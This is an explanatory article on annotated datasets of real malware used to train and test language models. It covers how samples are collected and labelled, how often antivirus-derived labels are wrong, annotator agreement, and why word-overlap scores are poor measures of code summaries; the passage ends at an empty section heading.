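# Annotated datasets of real malware for training and testing language models

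## What a malware dataset for language models contains

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving a stranger control of a machine. Security analysts take malware apart to learn how it works and how to stop it, but there is far too much to analyze by hand. *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (Bai, Jelodar and colleagues, 2026) argues for automating the work, citing figures that the testing institute AV-TEST registers more than 450,000 new samples a day. Large language models already read and explain ordinary code, so researchers have tried them on malware too. For that they need annotated malware datasets, which pair examples of real malware with labels or plain-language descriptions of what each program is.

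Each item in the collection is called a sample and consists of one program, script or software package. Most datasets also include benign (harmless) samples, because a model needs examples of both to learn to tell malware from ordinary software. A hash usually identifies each sample. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file, most often with the SHA-256 algorithm, and it changes completely if a single byte of the file changes.

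### The forms of code

The same program can reach a model in several forms, and some of them carry much less information than others. Take a harmless function, invented here, that computes the fee on an overdue library book:

```c
/* Fee in cents: 25 per day, never more than 500. */
int late_fee(int days_late) {
    int fee = days_late * 25;
    if (fee > 500) fee = 500;
    return fee;
}
```

This is source code, the form in which a programmer writes. The names and the comment explain the numbers. A compiler translates the function into instructions for a processor, and for a 32-bit Intel chip the result could be these twenty bytes:

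```
8B 44 24 04 6B C0 19 3D F4 01 00 00 7E 05 B8 F4 01 00 00 C3
```

A file made of such bytes is a binary. The comment has gone, and so have the names. In a real program these twenty bytes would sit among many thousands of others, often with nothing obvious to show where the function begins. A disassembler turns them back into assembly, a listing with one processor instruction per line:

```
mov  eax, [esp+4]
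imul eax, eax, 25
cmp  eax, 500
jle  LAB_00401013
mov  eax, 500
LAB_00401013: ret
```

A decompiler goes a step further and guesses at C-like code that would have the same effect:

```c
int FUN_00401000(int param_1) {
    int iVar1 = param_1 * 0x19;
    if (500 < iVar1) iVar1 = 500;
    return iVar1;
}
```

The arithmetic is still there (0x19 is hexadecimal for 25), but nothing shows that the result is money or that the input is a number of days. Calls to the operating system usually keep their names, though, so analysts rely heavily on them when reading decompiled malware.

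Malware authors seldom publish their source code, so analysts mostly have to start from the binary, as Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*. Working backwards from the binary is called reverse engineering. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, automate the first part of this process. They decompile Windows programs with Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool, and ask language models whether the resulting C code is malicious.

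Decompiling large numbers of programs takes a lot of computing time. For *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) prepared just under two million Windows programs as bytes, assembly and decompiled code. Extracting the bytes of the code sections took about a millisecond per program, disassembly 8 seconds and decompilation 14, and the whole job took more than two weeks on 256 processor cores. The tools also make mistakes, sometimes without warning. Even so, decompiled code was easier for the trained models to predict than assembly, and assembly was easier than bytes. The advantage was smaller when the models had to classify programs. Models given all three forms together tended to do best at detecting malware and tagging its behaviour.

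Scripts in languages such as PowerShell or JavaScript are distributed as text without being compiled, so names and comments can survive. Malware authors respond by obfuscating the code, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. An obfuscated `late_fee` might have a name of random letters and calculate the number 500 through a series of unnecessary sums. The equivalent for binaries is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and unpacks it only when it runs. Kurlandski and colleagues left out packed files because encrypted bytes look like random noise. *Large Byte Model* (Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, also leaves them out. Kurlandski and colleagues argue that an antivirus company would unpack a file before analysing it anyway. That is reasonable for common packers, but some malware resists unpacking,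 and a model trained without packed files gets no examples of it.

### Annotations and who supplies them

An annotation is any label or description attached to a sample. The main kinds differ mostly in how much they tell.

| Annotation | Invented example | Usual suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | "malicious" | Antivirus engines |
| Family: samples that share code or an origin | A name such as "examplebot" | Antivirus engines, analysts |
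| Behaviour tag | "ransomware"; "contacts a remote server" | Antivirus engines, pattern-matching rules, sandboxes |
| Written description | "Copies saved browser passwords and sends them to a remote server" | Analysts, language models, templates |

Antivirus engines are the easiest source of labels. VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 of them, returns the name that each product gives to a file. Dataset builders need a rule for turning these names into one verdict. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) counts a file as malicious if at least five engines with no known business ties to each other detected it, and as benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. It discards everything in between. The delay matters because engines often miss new malware at first. Products also disagree about family names. Tools exist to merge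 these names, but Bai and colleagues warn that the merged labels inherit the vendors' biases and cover new families poorly.

A pattern-matching rule tags files that contain a particular string or byte sequence. An analyst writes the rule once and can run it over millions of files. The rule matches only patterns the analyst anticipated, and obfuscation can hide those patterns.

Rules of this kind belong to static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file, usually in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs what the program does to files, settings and the network. This log, or sandbox report, can reveal what most packed programs do, because they have to unpack themselves to run. But sandboxes are slow and costly to operate, and some malware checks for a sandbox and hides its harmful behavior if it finds one. Kurlandski and colleagues note that static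 analysis misses any harmful part that a program downloads after it starts, because that part is not in the file on disk.

One training example in Störtz and colleagues' dataset combines a file's raw bytes with a statement that it is a 32-bit Windows program, a verdict of malicious, a family name, the threat type (ransomware) and a list of behaviours seen in the sandbox. But only about 23,000 of the 631,759 files, under 4%, have any sandbox behaviours, and 300,000 have just the basic file information and the verdict. A template turns the labels into sentences to produce each example's description, which reads like an analyst's summary but adds no information to the labels.

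Language models can write more detailed descriptions. For a second dataset, Störtz and colleagues compiled 44 open-source projects and recorded which bytes came from which line of C. A language model explained the C, and the team attached each explanation to the matching bytes, about 3.2 million pieces in all. The annotating model could therefore work from C, which is easier to interpret than the bytes the trained model learned from. Adding this data improved classification accuracy throughout, though it comes from ordinary software and describes no malware. An annotation that one model produces and another trains on is called a pseudo-label, and the second model learns its errors too.

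Human analysts are still the standard for checking other sources of labels, but they are slow. Anderson and Roth (2018) observe in *EMBER* that even a trained person can take a long time to decide whether a single binary is malicious. Bai and colleagues had experts sort 200 malware samples into ten categories, such as worm, ransomware and downloader. The samples came from SBAN, a large collection that pairs programs with natural-language descriptions. Each expert worked alone from the source code and a list of the system functions it called. The group then discussed disagreements and dropped any sample it could not agree on. Careful human work typically covers about this many samples, while an antivirus rule can label millions.

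### Training and testing

Unannotated code is still useful for training. In further pre-training, a model that has already learned from general text learns to predict the next piece of a program from the pieces before it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, uses the annotations. The model receives a sample with a question and learns to produce the recorded answer. Störtz and colleagues did further pre-training and then fine-tuning, and report accuracies from 69% for naming a file's malware family to 98% for naming the processor architecture it was built for. Kurlandski and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch and measured the gain from pre-training on unlabelled code, which averaged 1.1%. The largest gain was 28.6 points, for a model that scored 50% without pre-training, no better than guessing on a test set split evenly between malware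 and benign files.

Testing uses samples kept out of training. The tester compares the model's answer with the annotation, which serves as ground truth. This is simple for a one-word label. A description has no single correct wording, so testers measure how much the answer overlaps with a reference text or have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade it.

Annotation errors affect training and testing differently. In training, scattered errors matter less as the dataset grows, because the correct examples outnumber them, but adding more data with the same systematic errors does not help. If the engines behind the labels tend to flag any packed program, the model will learn that packing means malware. In testing, every wrong annotation distorts the score directly. If 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a model that classifies every sample correctly scores 95%, while one that has learned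 to repeat the labeller's mistakes scores 100%. This can easily happen when training and test labels come from the same source, and the score alone does not reveal it.

Repeated samples cause similar problems even when every label is right. Kurlandski and colleagues found that 1.9 million malicious files from SOREL-20M, a widely used public corpus, contained only about 720,000 distinct bodies of code. The files had different hashes, so a check for identical files would have missed the repetition. When the same code appears in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by memorizing it. Removing the duplicates lowered one existing classifier's score for tagging behaviour from 0.678 to 0.322 on a scale of 0 to 1, while its accuracy at plain detection, which uses less detailed labels, fell only from 97.6% to 97.0%.

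### Agreement between annotators

If two people annotate the same samples independently and often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, or the categories are unclear. The share of samples on which they agree is a natural measure, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

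The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is what two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random but used each label at their usual rate.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two analysts label each of 100 samples as ransomware or not. Both mark the same 2, each marks 5 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 88. They agree on 90 samples, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each uses the ransomware label 7% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. The low figure is reasonable, because the analysts agreed on only 2 of the 12 samples that either called ransomware. If they had agreed on 45 ransomware samples and 45 others, with the same number of disputes, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and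 kappa 0.80.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 88% of them, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rebalanced the numbers of passes and failures without changing the disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They advise against comparing kappa between studies with different label distributions, and call the usual verbal grades ("slight", "substantial") somewhat arbitrary. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* distinguishes low values caused by an outcome that really is common from those caused by an annotator who assigns it too readily.

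Bai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 for their experts before discussion. That is respectable for ten overlapping categories, but Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and they mention only "multiple" experts, so it is unclear which pair or average the figure refers to. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts' answers were correct. The categories are very uneven, with 82 trojans (programs that do harm without spreading themselves) and 44 backdoors, but 4 ransomware samples and no viruses. Since the scoring treated trojan and backdoor as the same answer, a model that always replied "trojan" would have scored 63%, compared with 71% for the best single model they tested.

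### From numerical features to readable code

Public malware datasets predate their use with language models and were built for other users. EMBER, which Anderson and Roth released in 2018, covers 1.1 million Windows files and is meant for training classifiers, programs that sort files into malicious and benign. It holds no code, partly for legal and security reasons. Instead, it describes each file with eight groups of measurements, such as its size, the system functions it imports and a count of how often each byte value occurs, plus a label of 1 (malicious), 0 (benign) or −1 (unlabelled). Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 vendors detected it, and they call the resulting dataset relatively "easy".

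In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) objected that a simple classifier already scored almost perfectly on EMBER and that a single yes-or-no label gave too little information. Their dataset covers nearly 20 million files. It includes the same kind of measurements as EMBER, behaviour tags inferred from vendors' labels, and about 10 million malware files altered so that they cannot run.

This was enough for a classifier, but a language model can do little with it. EMBER's byte count for `late_fee` would record four zeros, two F4s, two 01s and so on, and nobody could recover the library fee from those counts because they don't preserve the order of the bytes. SOREL-20M's malware files do contain code, but their tags are too coarse to teach a model to explain it.

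EMBER2024 added more types of label and a harder test. It covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs, with seven types of label and tag, including malware family, behaviour and the group behind an attack. Its most original part is a set of 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal detected at first. Joyce and colleagues' baseline classifier scored 0.997 out of 1 on the ordinary test files, using a measure of how well it finds malware without raising false alarms. It scored 0.572 when the malware came from the initially undetected set. Part of the drop occurred because benign files vastly outnumbered malicious ones in the harder test, but the malicious files were also ones that commercial products had initially missed. The dataset still contains only measurements, hashes and tags, so researchers who want the programs must download them from VirusTotal.

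Kurlandski and colleagues, who presented their work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, built their dataset around the code itself. They took programs from SOREL-20M and other sources, removed duplicates, and offer 4.11 terabytes of bytes, assembly and decompiled code on request. Their annotations are still family names and behaviour tags drawn from antivirus reports, and their models classify programs but do not describe them.

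## MASCOT: source code from GitHub, labelled by antivirus engines

Kurlandski and colleagues had to reconstruct readable code from binaries, but some malware has been published as original source code, with names and comments intact. For *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected 6,032 such projects for Windows from GitHub. The projects date from November 2000 to February 2025 and use 32 programming languages, most often Python (1,765 projects) and C++ (1,568). Li and colleagues wanted to study how malware evolves and did not have language models in mind. They believe theirs is the largest manually reviewed collection of malware source code.

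### Collecting the projects

The team first searched for words from news stories and security reports, the names of well-known malware families, and general terms such as "keylogger", a program that records what someone types. They also searched in languages other than English. A reviewer read each result's short description and its README, an introductory text that most projects include, to confirm that the project was malware. The reviewer also checked that it contained code, since some projects were only advertisements.

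After confirming a project, the reviewers looked through everything else its author had published, assuming that someone who had shared one piece of malware might have shared more. They also checked forks, which are copies that other users make to modify. Many forks differ from the original only in an edited README or a changed setting, so the team used GitHub's comparison tool to find and discard those. When a project turned out to be a collection of malware, they split it into separate samples and kept only the ones with source code. They added new search terms from all this material to their list and repeated the process.

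The work took about a year. *MASCOT-Android* (Li, S and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that keywords led to 41.4% of the Windows projects, known authors to 25.1%, existing collections to 21.3% and forks to 12.2%. The word "keylogger" alone accounted for 12.3%. Most of the projects date from 2014 or later because GitHub limits how many results it shows for each search. People who publish code on GitHub keep their copyright in it, which complicates any re-release.

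Removing trivial forks eliminates the most obvious duplicates, but forks with real changes remain, and malware authors copy code from one another. Li and colleagues traced functions from viruses and worms written around 2000 into backdoors and keyloggers written two decades later. A random split of MASCOT into training and test sets will therefore put related code in both.

### How many projects received labels

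The reviewers decided which projects were malware, and the team used antivirus engines to identify what kind. Engines scan executables, so the team first compiled the source code. They gave each project's README and folder structure to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which suggested how to compile it. They then uploaded the executables to VirusTotal and used two tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, to turn the engines' results into labels. Li and colleagues give counts only for the projects written in C and C++.

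| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Written in C or C++ | 2,259 |
| Executable available (627 included one, the team compiled 766) | 1,393 |
| Scanned on VirusTotal | 1,161 |
| Received a file label, such as format or language | 783 |
| Received a class label, such as "ransomware" | 368 |
| Received a family label | About 111 |

The team had no executable for 866 of the C and C++ projects and could not scan another 232 because of VirusTotal's restrictions. Of the 1,161 they scanned, 31.7% received a class label and 9.6% a family label, so about one in twenty of all the C and C++ projects has a family label. The paper's conclusion says MASCOT provides eight labels for most samples, which these counts do not support.

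No engine detected 9.9% of the scanned programs, although their developers had called them malware in the README. Li and colleagues label these programs "fully undetectable", which implies that the engines failed. In some cases they probably did. The team found that more than seventy engines missed programs containing functions copied from a 2009 worm, with the names unchanged. But an engine will also report nothing if a program does not work, or only demonstrates a technique and does no harm. It is impossible to tell from the README which of these applies, and Li and colleagues describe no test of whether the programs did what their developers claimed.

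### From antivirus names to one label

Suppose six antivirus products scan a file and give it these names, all invented.

| Product | Name |
|---|---|
| A | Trojan.Win32.Bramblet.a |
| B | Backdoor:Win32/Bramblet!gen |
| C, which licenses B's engine | Backdoor:Win32/Bramblet!gen |
| D | W32.Thornik.7734 |
| E | Spyware.KeyLogger.Pudjay |
| F | Malware (score 99) |

AVClass2 (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) splits each name at the punctuation, so Product A's name becomes "Trojan", "Win32", "Bramblet" and "a". The tool then looks up each word in a list of rules. Some rules merge different spellings of one term, so "downldr" and "dloader" both become "downloader". Others discard uninformative words, such as "malicious". Others add the tags that a tag implies, so a file tagged as a worm also receives the tag for malware that spreads itself. AVClass2 then ranks the tags by how many engines support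 each one, and in this example Bramblet is the top-ranked family.

AVClass2 also discards "trojan" by default. Sebastián and Caballero explain that vendors now use the word for anything they cannot classify more precisely. This may partly explain MASCOT's shortage of class labels, because a file that every engine labels only as a trojan gets no class. The 12 classes that Li and colleagues list do not include "trojan".

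*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) does more to interpret the names, using 934 rules for how 103 products name malware, so it can usually tell which part of a name is the family. It treats two common family names as synonyms if each appears in more than 95% of the scan reports that contain the other. If Bramblet and Thornik pass that test, product D's vote goes to Bramblet. Products B and C share an engine, so ClarAVy counts them as one vote. It also uses the whole set of scans to estimate how often each product mistakes one family for another, and weights the votes accordingly. The final label is still Bramblet, now with a confidence score.

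Both tools can only choose among the names that the antivirus products supply. If the file belongs to Pudjay, product E is right, but the other products will probably outvote it. If the file belongs to a family that no product named, neither tool can identify that family.

### How often the labels are wrong

Measuring the error requires family labels that don't come from antivirus engines. Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) took the labels in *MOTIF* from published analyst reports. They went through thousands of reports that 14 security organizations had released over five years, and kept those in which an analyst had examined the malware in detail and listed file hashes by family. The resulting dataset has 3,095 Windows files from 454 families. They also compiled the alternative names for each family (WannaCry has 15).

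AVClass, with its default settings, named the correct family for 46.78% of the files. A plain majority vote of the engines was right for 1,178 files and wrong for 719, and produced no majority for the other 1,198. Joyce and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.10% for the vote, but this excludes the files with no majority. Counting those files as failures lowers the accuracy to 38%. No engine gave the correct family for 18.64% of the files.

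AVClass had scored much better in earlier tests, above 0.9 out of 1 on the Drebin and Malheur datasets. But the ground truth for both came from antivirus votes, so those tests largely compared one antivirus vote with another.

MOTIF is harder to label than typical malware, because analysts write about what they find important and nearly a third of the files come from groups that carry out targeted attacks. This explains only part of the error, since the majority vote still reached only 68% when Joyce and colleagues left those files out. ClarAVy does better than its predecessors, scoring 64.16% on MOTIF against 51% to 54% for the current AVClass. Many of its mistakes are also confusions between related families. In a second test, on a collection called MalPedia, it wrongly assigned 168 files to Zeus, a well-known banking trojan, and 133 of them came from families built on Zeus's code.

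One remedy is to keep only the labels on which the engines broadly agree. On MOTIF, ClarAVy's labels were about 90% accurate when the confidence score was at least 70%. But its developers warn that the files that remain after this filtering are likely to be the ones antivirus products already handle well. For labels of "malicious" and "benign", requiring more engines to agree makes the labels more reliable but misses much more of the malware, according to *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps.

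More recent work on Android has confirmed the problem and shown how it affects training. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, collected 8,172 samples from 187 families and labelled them from 276 expert reports. When AVClass2 named a family, it differed from the experts' label 42.51% of the time, and ClarAVy's differed 37.11% of the time. Using both tools, as MASCOT does, gives little protection. Both named a family for 7,243 samples, and they agreed on the same wrong family for 25.38% of these, which is nearly a third of the cases where they agreed.

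The same team trained two existing malware classifiers on different sets of labels and tested them against the experts' answers. Both scored above 96% after training on expert labels and about 60% after training on ClarAVy's. When the team instead replaced an equal share of expert labels with random wrong ones, accuracy stayed between 88% and 92%, so both the pattern and the number of errors mattered. Some of the loss came from wrong names, because classifiers trained on ClarAVy's labels still grouped related samples fairly well.

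Expert reports can also be wrong. Kaspersky and IBM gave one sample different family names, and the team dropped it because they could not tell which was right. Still, unlike an antivirus name, an analyst's report contains evidence that others can check. Dataset builders continue to use the automatic tools because they take little work. For example, Joyce and colleagues used ClarAVy to label the families in EMBER2024.

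These error rates may not apply to MASCOT. MOTIF and AndroTruth contain malware that security companies had studied and named, whereas a hobbyist's keylogger from GitHub may not belong to any family that vendors track, in which case a missing family label is correct. Li and colleagues do not report checking the family labels that MASCOT does have against an independent source.

### Other collections of malware source code

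For *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) spent two years collecting 456 samples dating from 1975 to 2016. They searched virus-collecting sites, the magazines of malware-writing groups, forums and file-sharing networks as well as GitHub. They compiled and ran an initial 516 samples, tested what they did where possible, and discarded the 11.6% that were fake or that they could not test. These checks are stronger evidence that a sample is malware than a README is. MalSource also contains code from malware that criminals are known to have used, including Zeus. Most of the samples are old, however, and 318 are viruses. Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that new and sophisticated malware is the hardest to obtain.

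For *SourceFinder*, Rokon, Islam and colleagues (2020) searched GitHub with 137 keywords and downloaded 97,375 projects. They trained a classifier on the words in each project's title, description, topics, file names and README. It identified 8,644 projects as malware, of which 7,504 consisted mainly of source code. On projects that three computer scientists had labelled, 89% of those it identified as malware were malware (its precision), and it found 86% of the malware.

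Those scores are hard to reconcile with the full search. The three judges reviewed 1,000 random projects from the 97,375 and agreed that 313 were malware. At that rate, the full set would contain about 30,000 malware projects, more than three times as many as the classifier found. Either the random sample was unusual or the classifier misses far more than 14% of the malware. Rokon and colleagues checked 250 of the 7,504 projects by hand and offer those 250 as a separate, cleaner set.

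For MASCOT-Android, Li and colleagues first collected 1,093 Android projects by hand, which took five to six months, and then tried to automate the search. Their classifier uses only a project's README. It splits the text into fragments of two to ten characters and learns which ones are typical of malware projects. The team trained it on 8,772 READMEs from malware projects and 25,747 from software they assumed to be harmless, which was distributed through four app and package stores. On READMEs held back from training, it classified 96.28% correctly and flagged 1.06% of the harmless ones as malware.

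These figures provide little evidence about the code, because the reviewers had relied on READMEs to decide which projects were malware, and the classifier was learning to reproduce their judgements from the same text. The harmless examples were also easy to tell apart from malware. They were documentation for ordinary store software, which seldom resembles the READMEs of hacking tools made for legitimate security testing, and those tools are the ones most likely to be misclassified. Some projects contributed 20 to 40 READMEs each, and the paper describes no step to prevent READMEs from the same project from appearing in both the training and test sets.

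The team then tried the classifier on a week of GitHub activity from March 2025. It marked 83 projects as Android malware, and the reviewers found that 9 of them, or 11%, were benign. The comparable share in the first test, calculated from its figures, was about 3%; the 1.06% is the share of harmless READMEs that were flagged. Short texts and languages other than English caused several of the errors. A confidence cutoff of 0.5 would have removed all nine, but in the first test that cutoff also rejected 11.67% of all READMEs.

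| Collection | Samples | Source | Evidence of malice | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSource | 456 | Forums, magazines, virus sites, GitHub | Researchers compiled and ran the code | Year and broad type |
| SourceFinder | 7,504 | GitHub | A classifier, with 250 projects checked by hand | Type and platform, from keywords |
| MASCOT | 6,032 | GitHub | Reviewers read descriptions and READMEs | Antivirus tags for some samples |
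| MASCOT-Android | 1,093 | GitHub | Reviewers read READMEs | Date, origin and search term |

### Who publishes malware on GitHub

The three GitHub collections depend on authors who say that their code is malware. Rokon and colleagues say they can find only projects that "want to be found". Criminals who earn money from malware have good reason to keep its source code private, so the authors in these collections may not be typical of malware authors.

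Some GitHub authors seem to be malicious. Rokon and colleagues matched 18 usernames to accounts on hacking forums, where the owners appeared to be building a reputation. Other authors were security researchers. The most popular project in SourceFinder was theZoo, a malware archive.

Teaching material is common too. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (Masud, 2024) found 35,200 GitHub projects with a notice such as "for educational purpose only". ChatGPT assessed the 22,200 that had both a description and a README, and classified 9,294 of them as malicious in two separate runs. Its precision was 85% in a manual check of 100 of these. Working ransomware with such a notice can still do harm, and anyone can download it. But a program written to show students how ransomware works may lack the obfuscation and other defences of ransomware that has to avoid detection and removal on a victim's computer.

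Tools with legitimate uses are harder to classify. One of the projects that Li and colleagues use to illustrate MASCOT's function analysis shares its name, chntpw, with a long-established utility for resetting forgotten Windows passwords. In MASCOT-Android, they present as malware an app that replies to incoming text messages with the phone's location, though someone who has lost a phone could use it as well as a stalker. The MOTIF team did not count legitimate tools that attackers misuse, such as the testing framework Metasploit, as malware families.

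About 90% of the MASCOT programs that the team scanned were detected by at least one antivirus engine, which suggests that most of them are malicious. But a single detection is weak evidence, and engines often flag hacking tools whatever their purpose.

The mix of malware also differs from what analysts report. Keyloggers are the largest category in SourceFinder and among Masud's educational projects, and "keylogger" was MASCOT's most productive search word. A student can manage to write a basic keylogger. In AndroTruth, by contrast, 40% of the samples are banking trojans. Analysts' reports describe malware found in real attacks, but they aren't a neutral sample either, because analysts choose what to write about.

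Li and colleagues compare MASCOT with MalSource and conclude that modern malware has become lighter, because the average project has 5,721 lines of code in MASCOT and 6,567 in MalSource. Calleja and colleagues had found malware growing roughly tenfold per decade, and their later samples include Zeus, at 61,752 lines. The apparent reversal may only reflect a change from leaked criminal code to small public projects. Similarly, a language model that does well on MASCOT has shown that it can read malware people chose to publish, which may be easier to read than malware written to hide what it does.

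### Tags without descriptions

MASCOT contains no written descriptions of what its programs do. The closest equivalent is a set of function tags, which Li and colleagues extracted automatically from names and comments in the code. For one function in an email worm, the tags are "grab; start; found; print; window; send". According to a person who read the function, it watches the titles of open windows and, when one matches a target, collects the data and sends it off. The tags include some of the same words but omit the order of events and the condition that triggers the collection. Tags can also be uninformative, such as "something", which is listed for another function.

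The comments and names in source code may matter more for explaining malware than for detecting it. In MASCOT-Android, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 606 malicious and 606 benign apps. It was right 89.8% of the time with the original code, and 90.6% of the time when comments were removed and names were replaced by neutral ones, but the list of imported libraries was kept. A language model explaining a function in words would probably depend more on names than the classifier did, but MASCOT has no reference explanations to test this. Its READMEs describe whole projects, and the people who wrote them may exaggerate. Another dataset, MalS, has written summaries of individual functions in GitHub malware.

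## MalS and MalP: function summaries drafted by a model and revised by people

A model meant to help malware analysts needs descriptions of decompiled code, but these are slow to write without the original names and comments. In *MALSIGHT*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2024) described source code instead. Lu and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

A function that loads a game level illustrates the difference. It grows from 20 lines of source code to 117 lines after decompilation, with 29 more function calls and 29 more "if" statements. The example probably overstates the usual gap, because some of the extra calls are error checks that a compiler adds only when a developer asks for them.

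### Describing source code to annotate decompiled code

Lu and colleagues used SourceFinder to find 2,289 GitHub repositories of malware and extracted the functions written in C. Few of the functions had usable comments, so a language model (GPT-3.5-Turbo, according to the first version of the paper) wrote a summary of each one, and five experts helped review and refine the summaries. The resulting dataset, MalS, has 89,609 functions with summaries.

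The paper gives "close to 30K" functions before filtering. This can't be right, because more than that remained afterwards, and the filter only removed functions that were repeats, were shorter than five lines or had formatting problems. Both versions of the paper contain the figure, so it is unclear how many functions the team started with or how many were duplicates.

The malware label applies to whole repositories, and the filter does not remove ordinary functions, such as those a keylogger uses to read settings or format dates. Lu and colleagues analysed the topics of a quarter of MalS and found many functions dealing with locks, permissions and encryption, whereas a benign dataset had more game logic and driver calls. However, plenty of harmless software also encrypts files and checks permissions.

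For testing, the team built a second dataset, MalP, with 500 functions. They chose 20 repositories at random, compiled and decompiled the programs, and picked functions with "strong functionality characteristics". Each summary describes a function's source code but is paired with the decompiled version in the dataset. *C-ing Clearly* (2025), a later project on explaining binary code, takes a similar approach and favors model-written summaries over developers' comments, which can be terse.

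Choosing functions with a clear purpose probably made MalP easier to summarize than a typical decompiled program. More seriously, Lu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 20 repositories out of MalS. If they didn't, the model may have trained on the source code and summaries of the functions it was tested on. They acknowledge that weak filtering can cause such an overlap and inflate the results.

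### What five reviewers can check

Split evenly among five people, 89,609 summaries come to about 17,900 each. At one minute per summary, each person would need 299 hours, or about seven and a half 40-hour weeks. A minute is enough to notice that a summary is garbled or empty, but checking that it is correct requires reading the function and sometimes the functions it calls. At five minutes per summary, each person would need about 37 weeks.

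In a similar task described in *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three reverse engineers each rated 1,233 model outputs for decompiled code, a third of them summaries, in about two weeks. At that pace, reviewing MalS would take each of the five experts about 29 weeks. Source code is quicker to read than decompiled code, but the reverse engineers only scored the outputs from 1 to 5 and did not rewrite them.

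That estimate also assumes one reader per summary, which may not be enough. The three experts' agreement on summaries was 0.71 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people and for ordered scores. On 105 of the 411 summaries, their scores differed by at least two points and they had to meet to resolve the differences.

Having a model draft summaries and people revise them can work well on a smaller scale. For *BinXSight*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) spent 336 person-hours, or about three hours per program, on reference summaries of 110 whole programs, 19 of them malicious. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts from READMEs and source comments, or from threat reports where there was no source code. One expert revised each draft, and two others had to confirm it.

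Lu and colleagues don't report how many summaries the experts changed, how long the review took, or whether two people read the same summary. In the first version of their paper, they call the reviewers "volunteers" and don't mention any qualifications. It is safest to treat MalS as a set of GPT-3.5 summaries from which people have removed some errors. The volunteers also reviewed MalP, whose 500 summaries are few enough to check carefully, but Lu and colleagues don't describe that review separately. *AutoMalDesc*, by Apostu, Preda and colleagues, uses no human revision after an initial set of expert examples.

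### Two stages of training

Lu and colleagues had no large set of decompiled malware with descriptions, so they trained CodeT5+, a small language model for code, on two datasets in turn. The model first learned from MalS how to describe what malware does. It then learned to read decompiled code from 96,835 benign functions in Capybara, a dataset used for an earlier model called BinT5, which pairs decompiled functions with comments from their source code. The finished model, MalT5, has 0.77 billion parameters.

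According to the first version of the paper, the second stage changed only the encoder, which processes the code, and left the decoder, which generates the summary, as it was after MalS. The model could then adapt to a new form of code without losing its ability to describe malicious behaviour.

MALSIGHT, the complete system, also gives MalT5 hints about each function. It picks out the system calls and strings that remain in the decompiled code, searches GitHub for code that contains them, and has a general language model turn the top three results into a short note. It also summarises the innermost functions first, so when MalT5 reaches a function, it already has summaries of the functions called there.

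BinT5's results show why such hints could help. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) reports that the model performs worse when decompilation errors or stripping (the removal of names from a binary) take away relevant information.

### Why word overlap is a poor score

The older metrics compare a summary with a reference text by counting shared words. BLEU measures how many of the summary's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

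Suppose the reference is "The function copies saved passwords to a remote server", and two models produce these invented summaries:

- "The function copies saved settings to a local folder"
- "Sends stolen login details to an attacker"

The first summary shares six of its nine words with the reference but describes an ordinary backup. The second is close to the truth but shares only the word "to". This mismatch between wording and meaning is especially common in code summaries because so many use stock words such as "function", "return" and "initialize".

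Lu and colleagues also found that BLEU could give a score above 0.3 out of 1 to two short sentences that share no words. This happens because a common adjustment, meant to avoid zeros, adds one to both the number of matches and the total. A two-word summary with no matching words then scores (0 + 1) / (2 + 1), or a third, for single-word matches. Other versions of BLEU handle zeros differently.

Shang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how well such scores agree with experts. The correlation is 1 when two methods rank the summaries in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For summaries of decompiled code, BLEU reached 0.35, METEOR 0.36 and ROUGE-L 0.40. Nine LLM judges, which read the code and needed no reference summary, averaged 0.72.

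Word-overlap scores match human ratings better on some other data. Liu and colleagues tested several scores on two existing sets of code summaries. ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings was 0.80 on one set and 0.76 on the other. BLEU's was 0.72 on the first but −0.27 on the second, where it tended to give higher scores to summaries that people rated lower. A score that works on one dataset may fail on another, so each needs to be checked against ratings from people who have read the code.

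### How BLEURT-sum works

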